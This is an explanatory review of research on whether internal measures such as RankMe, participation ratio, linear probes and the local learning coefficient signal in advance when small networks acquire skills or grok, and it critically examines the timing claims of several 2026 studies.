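Each network learns all eight tasks at once. A prompt consists of the task name, the input and an equals sign, as in "ADD 23 45 =", and the network writes the answer one character at a time. Only the answer counts towards the loss. Every batch contains 64 fresh examples, drawn evenly from the eight tasks and three levels of difficulty. That makes 24 combinations of task and level, so each batch averages fewer than three examples of each. The six networks together give 144 combinations of network, task and level.

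The table shows when the smallest network acquired each skill in the five-network version.

| Task | The three levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 3, 5 or 8 digits | 700 | 800 | 800 |
| Reversing | 3, 5 or 8 digits | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Comparing two numbers | 1, 2 or 3 digits each | 1,400 | 300 | 300 |
| Parity | 4, 6 or 8 bits | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Sorting | 3, 5 or 8 numbers | 800 | 1,100 | 1,800 |
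| Addition | 1, 2 or 3 digits each | 2,000 | 7,500 | 19,500 |
| Modular arithmetic | Modulus up to 7, 13 or 23 | 3,000 | 8,400 | 16,000 |
| Multiplication | 1×1, 1×2 or 2×2 digits | 1,400 | 8,100 | Never |

Apart from the last entry, all 120 combinations in that version eventually met the 50% criterion. The combinations are not independent evidence, because levels of the same task resemble each other, as do networks of neighbouring sizes. Billa estimates that they are equivalent to about 40 independent ones.

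### Counting directions with RankMe

At a series of checkpoints, Billa fed each network 200 inputs from one task, recorded the hidden states in the last layer and computed their effective rank with a formula called RankMe. The hidden states form the rows of a matrix. The singular values of that matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly the states extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Then

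RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The sum in the exponent is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when all the shares are equal. If the singular values are 1, 1 and 0, the shares are ½, ½ and 0, the entropy is ln 2, and RankMe is 2.0. If they are 8, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.64, and RankMe is about 1.9. Counting the non-zero singular values would give 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. RankMe gives little weight to weak directions, so it does not depend on a cutoff for deciding which ones count as zero.

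In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used Roy and Vetterli's earlier formula to choose between image networks trained without labels when no labelled data was available to test them. Among networks trained by the same method, those with a higher RankMe score generally did better on later classification tasks. A high score was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and Garrido and colleagues warn against using it to compare different training methods.

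A higher RankMe value is not necessarily better in Billa's setting, because a network that only has to decide between "odd" and "even" could in principle do so with one direction. RankMe also doesn't measure what the directions represent. Its value would stay the same if every hidden state doubled in length, or if the network replaced one set of directions with another of the same relative strengths.

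### The collapse and the recovery

RankMe fell sharply on every task and in every network. It reached its minimum within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, depending on network size, and then rose again. The minimum, which Billa calls the collapse floor, differed between tasks. The table gives averages over five network sizes for the three slowest tasks.

| Task | Average floor | Standard deviation between sizes | Value before training, as a multiple of the floor |
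|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 2.1 | 0.2 | 4.8 to 9.5 |
| Addition | 3.9 | 0.7 | 4.3 to 6.8 |
| Multiplication | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 to 6.2 |

The floor for modular arithmetic stayed close to 2.0, even though the largest network has 210 times as many parameters as the smallest. Billa suggests that the floor is the smallest number of dimensions in which a network can represent the task. Modular arithmetic would need two dimensions because remainders fit on a circle, like the circles that Nanda and colleagues found in their network. For multiplication, the floor rose with the size of the network, so it cannot depend on the task alone.

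The explanation for modular arithmetic leaves it unclear why the networks' hidden states would already have had the shape of the solution at the floor, when the networks were still thousands of steps from being able to do levels 2 and 3 of the task. One circle would also not be enough, because each level mixes several moduli, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles for a single modulus.

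A RankMe near 2 can also come from more than two dimensions. For example, RankMe is 2.05 if one direction has 87% of the total and thirteen others have 1% each. A floor near 2 could therefore come from hidden states that are much alike but differ slightly in many directions.

There is a simple reason why they might be alike at that stage. A network that can't yet use its input does best by predicting each token according to how common it is, which means making nearly the same prediction every time. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports such a stage in all four language models it examined, whose predictions first approached the raw frequencies of words and later moved away from them. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, located these frequencies inside language models. They wrote the vector y that a model converts into scores for the next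 token as

y = λd + c

where d is a fixed direction, λ is a number that varies with the context, and c is the remainder, at right angles to d. With λ = 1 and no remainder, the model's prediction is approximately the frequency of each token in the training text. When a passage gives the model more to go on, λ falls. It stays high if the researchers shuffle the words.

This direction does not exist before training. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it formed within a few hundred steps, at nearly the same time in each. Liu and colleagues measured how far the distribution encoded by d was from the true frequencies, and that error fell about tenfold during this period.

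If something similar happens in Billa's networks, it would explain both the collapse and the recovery. Early in training, λd would dominate the last hidden state on every input, so the states would be almost parallel and RankMe would be close to 1. As the network learned to use its input, the remainders would grow and differ from one example to the next, and RankMe would rise. The frequencies would depend on the task named in the prompt, because addition answers consist of digits and parity answers consist of letters. That might be one reason the floors differ. Neither Billa nor Liu and colleagues tested this, but it would be easy to do. If a shared direction causes the collapse, subtracting the average hidden state before computing RankMe should remove most of it.

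Two other observations fit this account. The nearly parallel hidden states that Gopalani and Hu found also appeared only after training began. Billa also measured how quickly the strength of the hidden states declines from the strongest direction to the weakest. On the three slowest tasks, this rate before training was at most 1.2 times its value at the floor. That could happen if one direction grew far beyond the rest while the others kept roughly the same relative sizes. Billa prefers RankMe because it changes more, but the difference between the two measures also means that the size of the collapse depends heavily on the formula.

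### Later layers collapse more

Billa also computed RankMe separately for each layer. These are the values for modular arithmetic at the point of greatest collapse:

| Network | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million parameters, 4 layers | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| 7.4 million parameters, 6 layers | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| 25.2 million parameters, 8 layers | 14.8 | 2.3 |

The study reports that later layers collapsed more than earlier ones in all 32 combinations of the eight tasks and the four networks with at least four layers. In one revision, the count is 28 of 32. In the four exceptions, all layers collapsed to a similar degree. These were copying, reversing and sorting in the 85-million-parameter network, and reversing in the next smaller one. After a network learned a skill, its middle layers recovered more of their dimensions than its last layer did.

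Billa describes the collapse as spreading from the top of the network downwards, and proposes that the form of the output settles first and the earlier layers then adjust to support it. The last layer is closest to the loss, so it would receive the most direct training signal and change first. But the comparison between layers shows how far each one collapsed, not when. All layers collapsed in the same early period, and the numbers would be the same if the collapse had started in every layer at once and gone further in the last.

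The difference between layers may also arise simply because the first layer's hidden states are still close to the input tokens, which vary from example to example, while the last layer only has to contain a prediction. If the prediction is nearly constant, the last layer can be nearly constant too. When Billa froze individual layers during the collapse, only the smallest network showed a clear asymmetry between input and output layers.

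### A 100% rate that a clock would match

The claim that RankMe changes first on hard tasks became stronger between versions. In February 2026, Billa reported that it did so in 75 to 100% of cases, depending on the network. The later figure is 100% in every network, but it covers only one level of each of the three slowest tasks, so there are at most three cases per network.

The difference comes from sorting, which was one of four hard tasks in the February version but was moved to the easy group in the revision. If sorting still counted as hard, the revised rate would be 100% in the two smallest networks and 75% in the other three, which learned to sort before RankMe had recovered.

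The reason for the move was that sorting had much earlier acquisition steps in the revision. At level 2, they fell from between 4,000 and 9,000 in February to between 600 and 1,200. The acquisition criterion also changed, from 10% accuracy at five consecutive checkpoints to 50% at three. A higher accuracy requirement should make a skill appear later in the same run, so the new criterion can't explain the earlier steps, and the underlying measurements must have changed too.

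A larger difficulty is that the division into easy and hard tasks depends on when the networks learned them. Except for parity in some networks, easy tasks are those the networks learned during or soon after the collapse, within about 2,500 steps. Hard tasks took longer. At level 2, no network in the five-network version learned a hard task before step 2,600, and the collapse was over by step 1,000, so the collapse was almost bound to come first. Using step 1,000 itself as the precursor, without measuring the hidden states, would also have given a precursor rate of 100% in those cases.

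The results for the easy tasks are what one would expect from such a clock. In the revision, RankMe led in three of the five easy tasks in each of the two smallest networks, but in none in the three larger networks, which learned these tasks sooner. Billa notes that two of these networks had fewer than three RankMe measurements before they acquired the easy tasks, too few to detect a short lead. The rate for all tasks also rose when Billa required accuracy to stay above 50% for ten checkpoints instead of three, going from 71% to 100% in the smallest network. The hidden states were the same, but the longer requirement dated acquisition later, which left more time for the collapse and recovery to finish first.

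The lead times have the same weakness. In the smallest network, the collapse was over by step 1,000, and the network learned the three levels of addition at steps 2,000, 7,500 and 19,500. The lead grows from about 1,000 steps to more than 18,000, but almost all of that variation comes from when the network learned each level. An observer at step 1,000 would have seen a collapse on every task and could not have used it to predict which skill would take ten times as long to learn as another.

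The smallest network never learned level 3 multiplication, the only such failure in the five-network version. Its hidden states collapsed like the others, so an alarm based on the collapse would have been false. The network did make progress on this task. Its log-probability passed the midpoint at step 1,500, and its accuracy came close to 50% without staying there. One failure is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but if the collapse happens in every network on every task, that rate will approach 100% in any larger set of failed runs.

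### Whether the depth of the collapse helps

The collapse happens at the same time for all tasks, but its depth varies, so the floor might still help predict what comes next. Billa tested whether ranking pairs of tasks by their RankMe values at the floor matched the order in which the network learned them. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Pairs of tasks | Correct order |
|---|---|
| One easy and one hard | 65 of 70 (93%) |
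| Both hard | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Both easy | 23 of 44 (52%) |
| Pairs whose order differs between network sizes | 9 of 35 (26%) |

The floor separates easy tasks from hard ones well, but we can predict without it that a network will learn to copy three digits before it learns to multiply two-digit numbers. Among easy tasks, the floor did no better than guessing. It did somewhat better among hard tasks, but with only 13 pairs that result is also compatible with chance.

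The pairs in the last row are the most demanding test, because the tasks alone don't determine which is learned first. At level 3, for instance, the smallest network learned modular arithmetic at step 16,000 and addition at step 19,500. The next larger one learned addition first, at step 8,800, and modular arithmetic at step 12,000. The floor for modular arithmetic was near 2 in both networks, so it didn't predict the reversal. This stability makes the floor look like a property of the task, but a floor that hardly changes with network size can't predict an order that does.

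The recovery differs between tasks, so it could help predict when a network will learn each one, but the evidence that it does is weak. Before the networks acquired the skill, RankMe rose to between about 8 and 12 on addition and to more than 15 on multiplication. The size of the recovery correlated with the acquisition step (0.74), but a task that a network learns late has had more time to recover, so the correlation would appear even if the two were unrelated. The speed of the recovery, which avoids this problem, did not predict the order in which a network learned the tasks. Billa tested thirteen measures, including several based on gradients and curvature, and across all eight tasks none of them led in more than 69% of cases at every network size.

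Someone who wants to know when a skill will appear therefore learns almost nothing from the collapse beyond the fact that training has begun. Billa doesn't present it as a forecasting tool and reports most of the results that count against using it as one. RankMe takes only about one second to compute per checkpoint in the smallest network, and a version that removed whatever all tasks have in common might be more useful.

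### What a linear probe can read

RankMe counts directions without regard to their content, so Billa trained linear probes to find out whether the hidden states already contained the answers. For each task and checkpoint, a logistic regression predicted the correct next character of the answer from a hidden state. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the probe was right more often than the network itself on all eight tasks and in all five networks of the earlier version, a pattern Billa calls hidden learning.

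The table shows the share of characters that the probe got right, first on the untrained network and then at that last checkpoint.

| Task | 405,000 parameters: untrained | 405,000 parameters: before acquisition | 85 million parameters: untrained | 85 million parameters: before acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Reversing | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Comparing | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
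| Parity | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sorting | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Addition | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Modular arithmetic | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Multiplication | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Many of these scores were high before any training. A network with random weights can't have learned parity, yet the probe predicted 87 to 92% of the characters correctly, depending on the network. The format of the answers explains most of this. The networks write their answers as words, "ODD" or "EVEN", and only the first letter requires knowledge of the input. After an O, for example, the remaining letters are always D and D. A probe that guesses the first letter and spells the rest correctly gets 2.5 out of 3 letters right on average for "ODD" and 3.5 out of 4 for "EVEN", or about 86% overall. An untrained network's hidden states still carry traces of the letters written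 so far, which are nearly all the probe needs.

Comparing two numbers has the same problem more severely, because the answers are "LESS", "EQUAL" and "GREATER". On these two tasks, the score hardly changed during training, so there is no sign of hidden learning. The score is high because a probe can do well even with an almost random representation of the input.

Billa treats the untrained score as a baseline and counts only the gain over it. This correction is sensible and leaves clear gains in the smallest network for copying, reversing, sorting, addition and multiplication. However, the probe and the network are still held to different standards, because the probe gets credit for each correct character and the network only for a completely correct answer.

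For addition, the difference between the probe's score and the network's accuracy may come entirely from the scoring. In the current version, which gives a higher probe score for addition, the probe got 0.75 of the characters right, while the network's accuracy on whole answers was 0.43. The sum of two two-digit numbers has two or three digits. If a network gets each digit right with a probability of 0.75, and the errors are independent, it will get 0.75² = 0.56 of the two-digit answers and 0.75³ = 0.42 of the three-digit answers completely right. The observed 0.43 is within that range, so the network may well have been using everything that the probe could find.

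The same calculation gives a different result for copying, where the probe scored 0.81 and the network 0.00. A network that got 81% of digits right would copy about 53% of three-digit strings correctly, 35% of five-digit strings and 19% of eight-digit strings. The network's accuracy of zero is far below all of these, so its hidden states contained information about the digits that its output did not reflect.

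Part of that gap could come from the probe's training. A probe for copying has weights fitted to copying alone, while the network has one set of output weights for all eight tasks, and these were still changing. The digits could be available in the hidden states well before the output weights can decode them. That is a real internal change ahead of behaviour, but it gives little warning, because the smallest network learned to copy within 800 steps and the lead can have been a few hundred steps at most.

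For the slower tasks, the probe scores in the table don't establish a lead time. They come from the last checkpoint before acquisition, when a network may already be close to 50% accuracy, as it was on addition. A gain of 0.18 at that point could have built up over thousands of steps or appeared just before the skill. To date the gain, one would have to apply the same kind of threshold to the probe's whole curve as to the network's accuracy, and score both character by character, as is done for log-probability.

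The probes do help interpret the differences between layers. For addition and multiplication, Billa found probe gains two to six times as large in deep layers as in shallow ones. On multiplication, the gain rose from 0.06 in the first layer to 0.21 in the second in the smallest network, and from 0.12 in the first layer to 0.24 in the fifth in the six-layer network. Deeper layers also had lower RankMe, so they used fewer directions while making more of the answer readable. A low effective rank therefore doesn't by itself mean that a layer has lost what it needs for the task.

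Billa takes the probe results as evidence that the collapse prepares the network for each task. Modular arithmetic is the hardest case for this interpretation. It had the lowest and most stable floor, and on the middle level its collapse came thousands of steps before acquisition in every network. Yet by the time just before acquisition, a linear probe on the last layer had gained only 0.06 over its result before training in the smallest network, 0.03 to 0.04 in two others, and zero in the remaining two. If the networks were preparing for the task during that time, this probe detected little or none of it.

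## Dimension during grokking: signals that lead and signals that lag

Billa's networks trained on newly generated examples. Internal dimension also falls in networks that memorise a fixed training set and grok much later. In one study published in 2026, the fall came about 264,000 steps before grokking, and in another from the same year it came about 18,000 steps after. Much of the difference arises because the researchers dated different falls in different parts of the network.

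### An early fall in the hidden states

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, trained an MLP with hidden layers of 128 numbers on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. The study measures dimension with the participation ratio. After subtracting the average hidden state, let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be the variances of the states along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

D = (Σμₖ)² / Σμₖ²

If five directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio D is 5. D gives strong directions more weight than RankMe does. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a RankMe of 1.9, but the variances are proportional to the squares of these values, 64:1:1, so D is only 1.06.

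In the four of five runs that grokked, the participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer fell below half its initial value at step 19,100 on average. Grokking came about 264,000 steps later, at step 283,400 on average.

However, Kazanskii also describes a later fall in the same kind of run. Dimension stayed high for most of training, then collapsed near the transition, most sharply in the deepest layer. The paper gives no lead time for this collapse, but it must be far shorter than the 264,000 steps between the early halving and the transition.

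Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found a reason to be cautious about early falls in dimension. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and tracked the effective rank of the weights that carry hidden states into the MLP. All 29 runs that grokked had memorised the training set by step 250, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

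Random initial weights spread over all directions. Weight decay multiplied them by 0.999 at every step, so about 2% of their original size was left after 4,000 steps. As they shrank, effective rank fell to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later grokked.

Effective rank fell more sharply later, after grokking. This fall was steepest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, however late that was. From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60% in the runs that grokked, but by only 15 to 23% in seven runs that memorised without grokking.

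Weight decay may also explain most of Kazanskii's early halving. With that study's learning rate and weight decay, the initial weights would shrink to about 15% of their size by step 19,100. This is only a rough guide, because the halving was in hidden states rather than weights. The run that never grokked could have helped settle the question, but Kazanskii left it out of the timing analysis.

### Compressing the hidden states on purpose

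Kazanskii also tested whether forcing dimension down makes a network grok sooner. The method, Geometric Dimensionality Regularization, adds a penalty to the loss. With the variances in order from largest to smallest, the penalty for one layer is

P = μₘ₊₁ + μₘ₊₂ + …

where m is the target dimension. If the variances are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the target is 2, the penalty is 2. The penalty applies to every hidden layer. It normally starts at step 2,000 in the MLP, to give the network time to memorise first, and its strength rises smoothly from zero.

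With the best settings, the average grokking step on modular addition fell from 362,100 to 6,900, a 52-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 39-fold on modular division and about 23-fold on combining permutations. Runs that never grokked enter the averages as step 500,000.

On addition, runs with target dimensions of 16, 32 and 64 averaged 7,000 to 8,000 steps, while those with targets of 8 or lower averaged 15,000 to 18,000 and varied more. Runs with a target of 48 averaged 14,500, probably because a few were slow. Kazanskii suggests that the benefit comes from suppressing many weak directions, which memorising solutions tend to use, rather than from reaching a particular dimension.

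The starting step had a larger effect. These are averages over ten runs on addition with a target of 16:

| Penalty starts at step | Average grokking step | Steps from start of penalty to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21,900 | 21,400 |
| 1,000 | 12,700 | 11,700 |
| 2,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| 4,000 | 8,100 | 4,100 |
| 8,000 | 21,400 | 13,400 |
| 16,000 | 25,500 | 9,500 |

Compressing the hidden states too early may stop useful structure from forming. If the compression penalty starts late, part of the delay is the wait for it to start.

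These experiments are good evidence that compressing hidden states can speed up grokking in this MLP, but weaker evidence that the early halving leads to grokking in ordinary training. With the penalty, the halving happened about 15,000 steps earlier and grokking about 277,000 steps earlier. If grokking followed the halving after a fixed delay, both would have moved by the same amount.

The speed-up was also large partly because the baseline was slow. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, without the penalty, cut the average grokking step to 27,200. In transformers, the penalty sped up grokking by only 1.5 to 2 times, and it hurt wider ones. At width 128, all five transformers grokked without the penalty, but only one of five did with the penalty, whose target was still 4.

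Mehendale and Chopra found that limiting the rank of weight matrices did not speed up grokking. They replaced a matrix with the product of two smaller ones, which caps its rank from the first step. Using a product changes training even without a cap, so their control was a full-rank product. Capping the MLP's input weights at rank 32 left the average grokking step almost unchanged, at 14,350 compared with 14,100 for the control. Caps of 24 and 16 made some runs fail, although the finished network needs a rank of only about 13 there. Caps on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking.

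Their experiments on a separate MLP show why the control matters. The ordinary network grokked at step 12,483, and the control, which used only the full-rank product, grokked at step 1,667. With a cap of 64 directions, grokking came at step 2,450, about five times sooner than in the ordinary network but later than in the control.

This doesn't directly contradict Kazanskii, because capping weights from the first step differs from penalising hidden states after memorisation. But Kazanskii did not test an equally strong penalty that ignored dimension, so some of the speed-up could come from the extra regularisation itself.

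### Falls at and after the transition

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, measured local dimension, the number of directions in which hidden states vary within a small neighbourhood. A circle has a local dimension of 1, although it takes up two dimensions. In a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 197, the second layer's local dimension rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation, then dropped to about 5 as the network grokked. A prominent loop appeared in the embedding at about the same time, as expected if the network was arranging the numbers in a circle. The checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so a short lead or lag would be hard to see.

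In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) studied how long compression continues after grokking. In the main experiments, an MLP learns addition or multiplication modulo 59 with its total weight norm held at a chosen value. Truong computed the embedding's effective rank from its squared singular values and dated grokking to the step where test accuracy reached 90%.

In the runs that grokked fastest on addition, effective rank was about 50 at the grokking step and eventually fell to about 7. In settings where effective rank fell substantially, its value at grokking was typically 3 to 5 times its final value. In transformers, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

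A measurement taken at grokking can therefore be misleading about the finished network. Two networks at neighbouring weight norms had effective ranks of 46 and 48 when they grokked, but ended at about 42 and about 12, respectively. The network that ended at about 42 never quite reached perfect test accuracy.

Truong counts compression as finished once effective rank has completed 90% of its fall from its value at grokking to its final value. For a fall from 50 to 7, the threshold is about 11. Compression finished a median of 18,000 steps after grokking on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, roughly as long as grokking itself took. The lag on addition was 11,500 steps with an 80% threshold and 24,750 with a 95% threshold. This method can only find a lag, because the search starts at the grokking step.

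Much of the compression may already have happened by the time a network groks. Truong also calculated how much of the total fall in effective rank from initialisation was complete at grokking. For example, if effective rank started at 50, was 24 at grokking and ended at 20, the share would be 26/30, or 87%. The measured share was 87% in a transformer without layer normalisation, 25% in an otherwise identical transformer with it, and 66% in the MLP.

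These shares come from only a few runs, so the numbers are uncertain. Truong suspected that layer normalisation delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. But a simpler step that only rescaled the embedding vectors left the share at 0.90, which is evidence against that explanation. Some of the early compression may be an automatic effect of weight decay on random weights, since the share counts compression from the start of training.

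### Two signals about a thousand steps ahead

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter lead. It tracks H, the entropy used in the RankMe formula, divided by its maximum value. H is computed from the share of the last hidden states' variance along each direction, and is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and 0 when it lies along only one. In the one-layer transformer, which has 128 directions, H fell from 0.78 at the start to 0.61 at grokking. This corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 44 to about 19.

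In all ten runs on addition modulo 97, H fell by more than 0.05 within a 1,000-step window before test accuracy reached 99%, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. Truong and colleagues also describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that every run crosses before grokking, but this is the average value of H at grokking, and one run was still at 0.654 when it grokked. On combining permutations, which the network learned faster, the same test for a rapid fall in H gave an early signal in only five of ten runs.

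They also used the distance from 0.609 to forecast the time remaining:

Steps remaining = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.70, the formula gives about 4,700 steps, but the 95% range extends about 6,000 steps in either direction. The reported average error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made just before grokking, when almost all of the predicted time has already passed.

To test whether the fall in entropy matters for grokking, Truong and colleagues mixed each example's last hidden state with 10% of another example's at every training step. This kept entropy higher and delayed grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average. The delay was longer when they also matched the weight norm to that of ordinary runs. However, the other example usually has a different answer, so mixing could slow learning for reasons unrelated to entropy. Low entropy is also not enough for grokking. In an MLP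 learning addition modulo 41, entropy fell to 0.15, but the network had not grokked after 80,000 steps.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, used a measure that depends on the answers as well as the geometry. It groups unseen examples by their correct answer and finds the centre of each group's last hidden states. The inter/intra-class distance ratio is then

R = average squared distance between centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre

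R rises when examples with the same answer move together and groups with different answers move apart. Golwala trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 97 and set a threshold for R at 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs, R crossed this threshold 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, with an average lead of 950 steps. The weight norm crossed its own threshold an average of 450 steps after grokking.

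Part of this lead is the time test accuracy takes to climb. In five other runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the flag was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing. Much of the lead would disappear with a lower accuracy criterion. Computing the ratio also requires unseen examples with known answers, which an observer could use to measure test accuracy or test loss directly. Golwala does not compare the ratio with test loss as an early signal.

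The lead also shrank when the network had more training data. With 20% of the multiplication table, the flag came 3,400 steps before grokking, and with 40% it came 500 steps after. But the 40% run grokked at step 3,000, so a flag based on the value at step 3,000 could not have come before grokking.

### Which event, and against which accuracy

The table compares the main results. Times are averages or medians over runs, except for the local dimension result, which comes from curves averaged over several runs.

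| Study | Quantity and location | Internal event | Test accuracy that counts as grokking | Timing of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii | Participation ratio, deepest hidden layer of an MLP | Falls below half its initial value | Almost 100%, sustained for 100 steps | 264,000 steps before |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Effective rank, MLP input weights in a transformer | Sharp fall begins | 95% | 1,888 steps before |
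| Truong and colleagues | Spectral entropy, last hidden states of a transformer | Falls by more than 0.05 in 1,000 steps | 99% | 1,020 steps before |
| Golwala | Class-distance ratio, last hidden states of a transformer | Reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 | 95% | 950 steps before |
| Tang and colleagues | Local dimension, second layer of a transformer | Drops sharply | Visible rise in accuracy | About the same time |
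| Mehendale and Chopra | Effective rank, MLP input weights in a transformer | Sharp fall is steepest | 95% | 905 steps after |
| Truong | Effective rank, embedding of an MLP | Completes 90% of its remaining fall | 90% | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |

A claim that geometry changes first therefore has to specify the quantity measured, the part of the network, the event being timed and the accuracy criterion. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, changing only the event or the criterion reverses whether geometry or accuracy comes first. The sharp fall in effective rank began 1,888 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, but in 28 of 29 runs accuracy had already passed 10% when the fall began.

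Whether a network seems to have become simpler can also depend on how its directions are counted. Mehendale and Chopra removed the weakest directions from the first layer of their MLP to see how many it needed. The network needed about 110 of 128 directions to keep 99% of its test accuracy at grokking, but only 65 by step 20,000. It needed about 122 to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values, both before grokking and at step 20,000. The right answer's lead over the next best had grown more than fourfold, so the network could lose more directions without changing its answers.

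In the transformer, the number of directions needed to preserve the outputs fell. For most of the matrices, it was halfway through its fall 740 to 960 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, when test accuracy was already about 60%. The restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues, which tracks the circuit for modular addition, was halfway through its fall about 1,000 steps earlier. Truong also cites a measure of circuit synchronisation that changes before grokking, so signals from the circuit may come earlier than the compression that accompanies grokking.

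Some of these events also cannot be recognised during training. An observer can detect Kazanskii's halving or Golwala's flag when it happens, but finding the steepest fall requires later measurements. Truong's end of compression also depends on the final value, which can depend on when training stops. In one MLP setting, effective rank stayed near 22 after grokking and then, much later, fell to about 4 as the weight norm roughly doubled. If training had stopped while the rank was still near 22, compression would have seemed to end much sooner.

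## Signals from the loss landscape: complexity, curvature and gradients

Hidden states and weight matrices describe a network at one checkpoint. Other measurements describe how the loss would change if the weights moved slightly from their values there. Researchers picture the loss as a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. The gradient gives the slope, curvature is how quickly the slope changes, and a basin is a region of low loss.

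During the plateau in grokking, the training loss is already close to zero and barely changes as the weights move, but the shape of the loss landscape around them can still change.

### Complexity as the volume of a basin

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

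V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

With one weight and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when the weight is between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this region is 2√ε, so λ is ½. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, λ is ½ again. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. It is lower in neural networks because many combinations of their weights can change without affecting the loss.

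Nobody can compute this volume directly for thousands of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, a program moves the weights around using gradient steps plus random noise, with a pull back towards the start. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. If many directions cost nothing, the average loss barely rises and the estimate is low.

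*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls measuring the LLC "extremely non-trivial". Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, note that the method assumes the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values. Settings also vary a lot between studies. Billa used a pull towards the checkpoint 2,000 times as strong as the one in the grokking study described next, so the sizes of the two studies' estimates are not comparable.

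### Grokking as a move between basins

Singular learning theory is Bayesian, so it gives each setting of the network's weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. If two basins have the same training loss, the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) gets more of the total probability, by a factor of about n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference in λ. With 1,100 examples, a difference of 1 makes that basin about 1,100 times more probable.

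In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use this to describe grokking as a move from a complex memorising basin to a simpler one that generalises. They stress that the theory concerns which basin is preferred, and that when the move happens depends on the training process.

However, their formulas do not show that the general basin is simpler. For a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons learning addition modulo 53, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorisation and about 80,900 for the general solution. These results are not directly comparable, because the memorisation formula assumes a frozen first layer and so includes only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network can have a lower λ than the formula for the general solution gives. The network would effectively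 have to use only about a third of its neurons for λ to fall below 27,100.

The evidence for the move therefore comes from measurements by Cullen and colleagues. Averaged over 100 random starts, the estimated LLC peaked before the main rise in test accuracy, then fell as accuracy climbed. Its curve closely followed the test loss, although the estimate used only training examples. The estimate could be useful to someone with no test examples, but an observer who can measure test loss would learn little more about timing from it. A peak is also recognisable only after the value has dropped, and Cullen and colleagues don't report how long before the rise in accuracy it occurs.

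They compared the LLC with a more familiar measure, the trace of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the trace is their sum. The two measures rose and fell together until the network had generalised. Then the LLC kept falling while the trace started to rise. This can happen if some directions become flat while others become more sharply curved. For example, if the loss changes from w₁² + w₂² to 50w₁², the LLC falls from 1 to ½ while the trace rises from 4 to 100.

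### The LLC in networks with many skills

According to Billa, an earlier language-model study by Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found that changes in the LLC coincided with changes in behaviour. In Billa's smallest network, which learned eight tasks at once, the LLC peaked near step 400 and then declined continuously. But in a graph caption in the same paper, Billa describes it as rising with accuracy on modular arithmetic, so it is not entirely clear how the LLC changed during this run.

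Billa concludes that the LLC had no discrete event that could serve as a precursor, but this depends on what counts as an event. The LLC peaked at step 400, before the network learned any of the hard tasks. If peaks counted, the LLC would have the same perfect but uninformative record on the hard tasks as effective rank.

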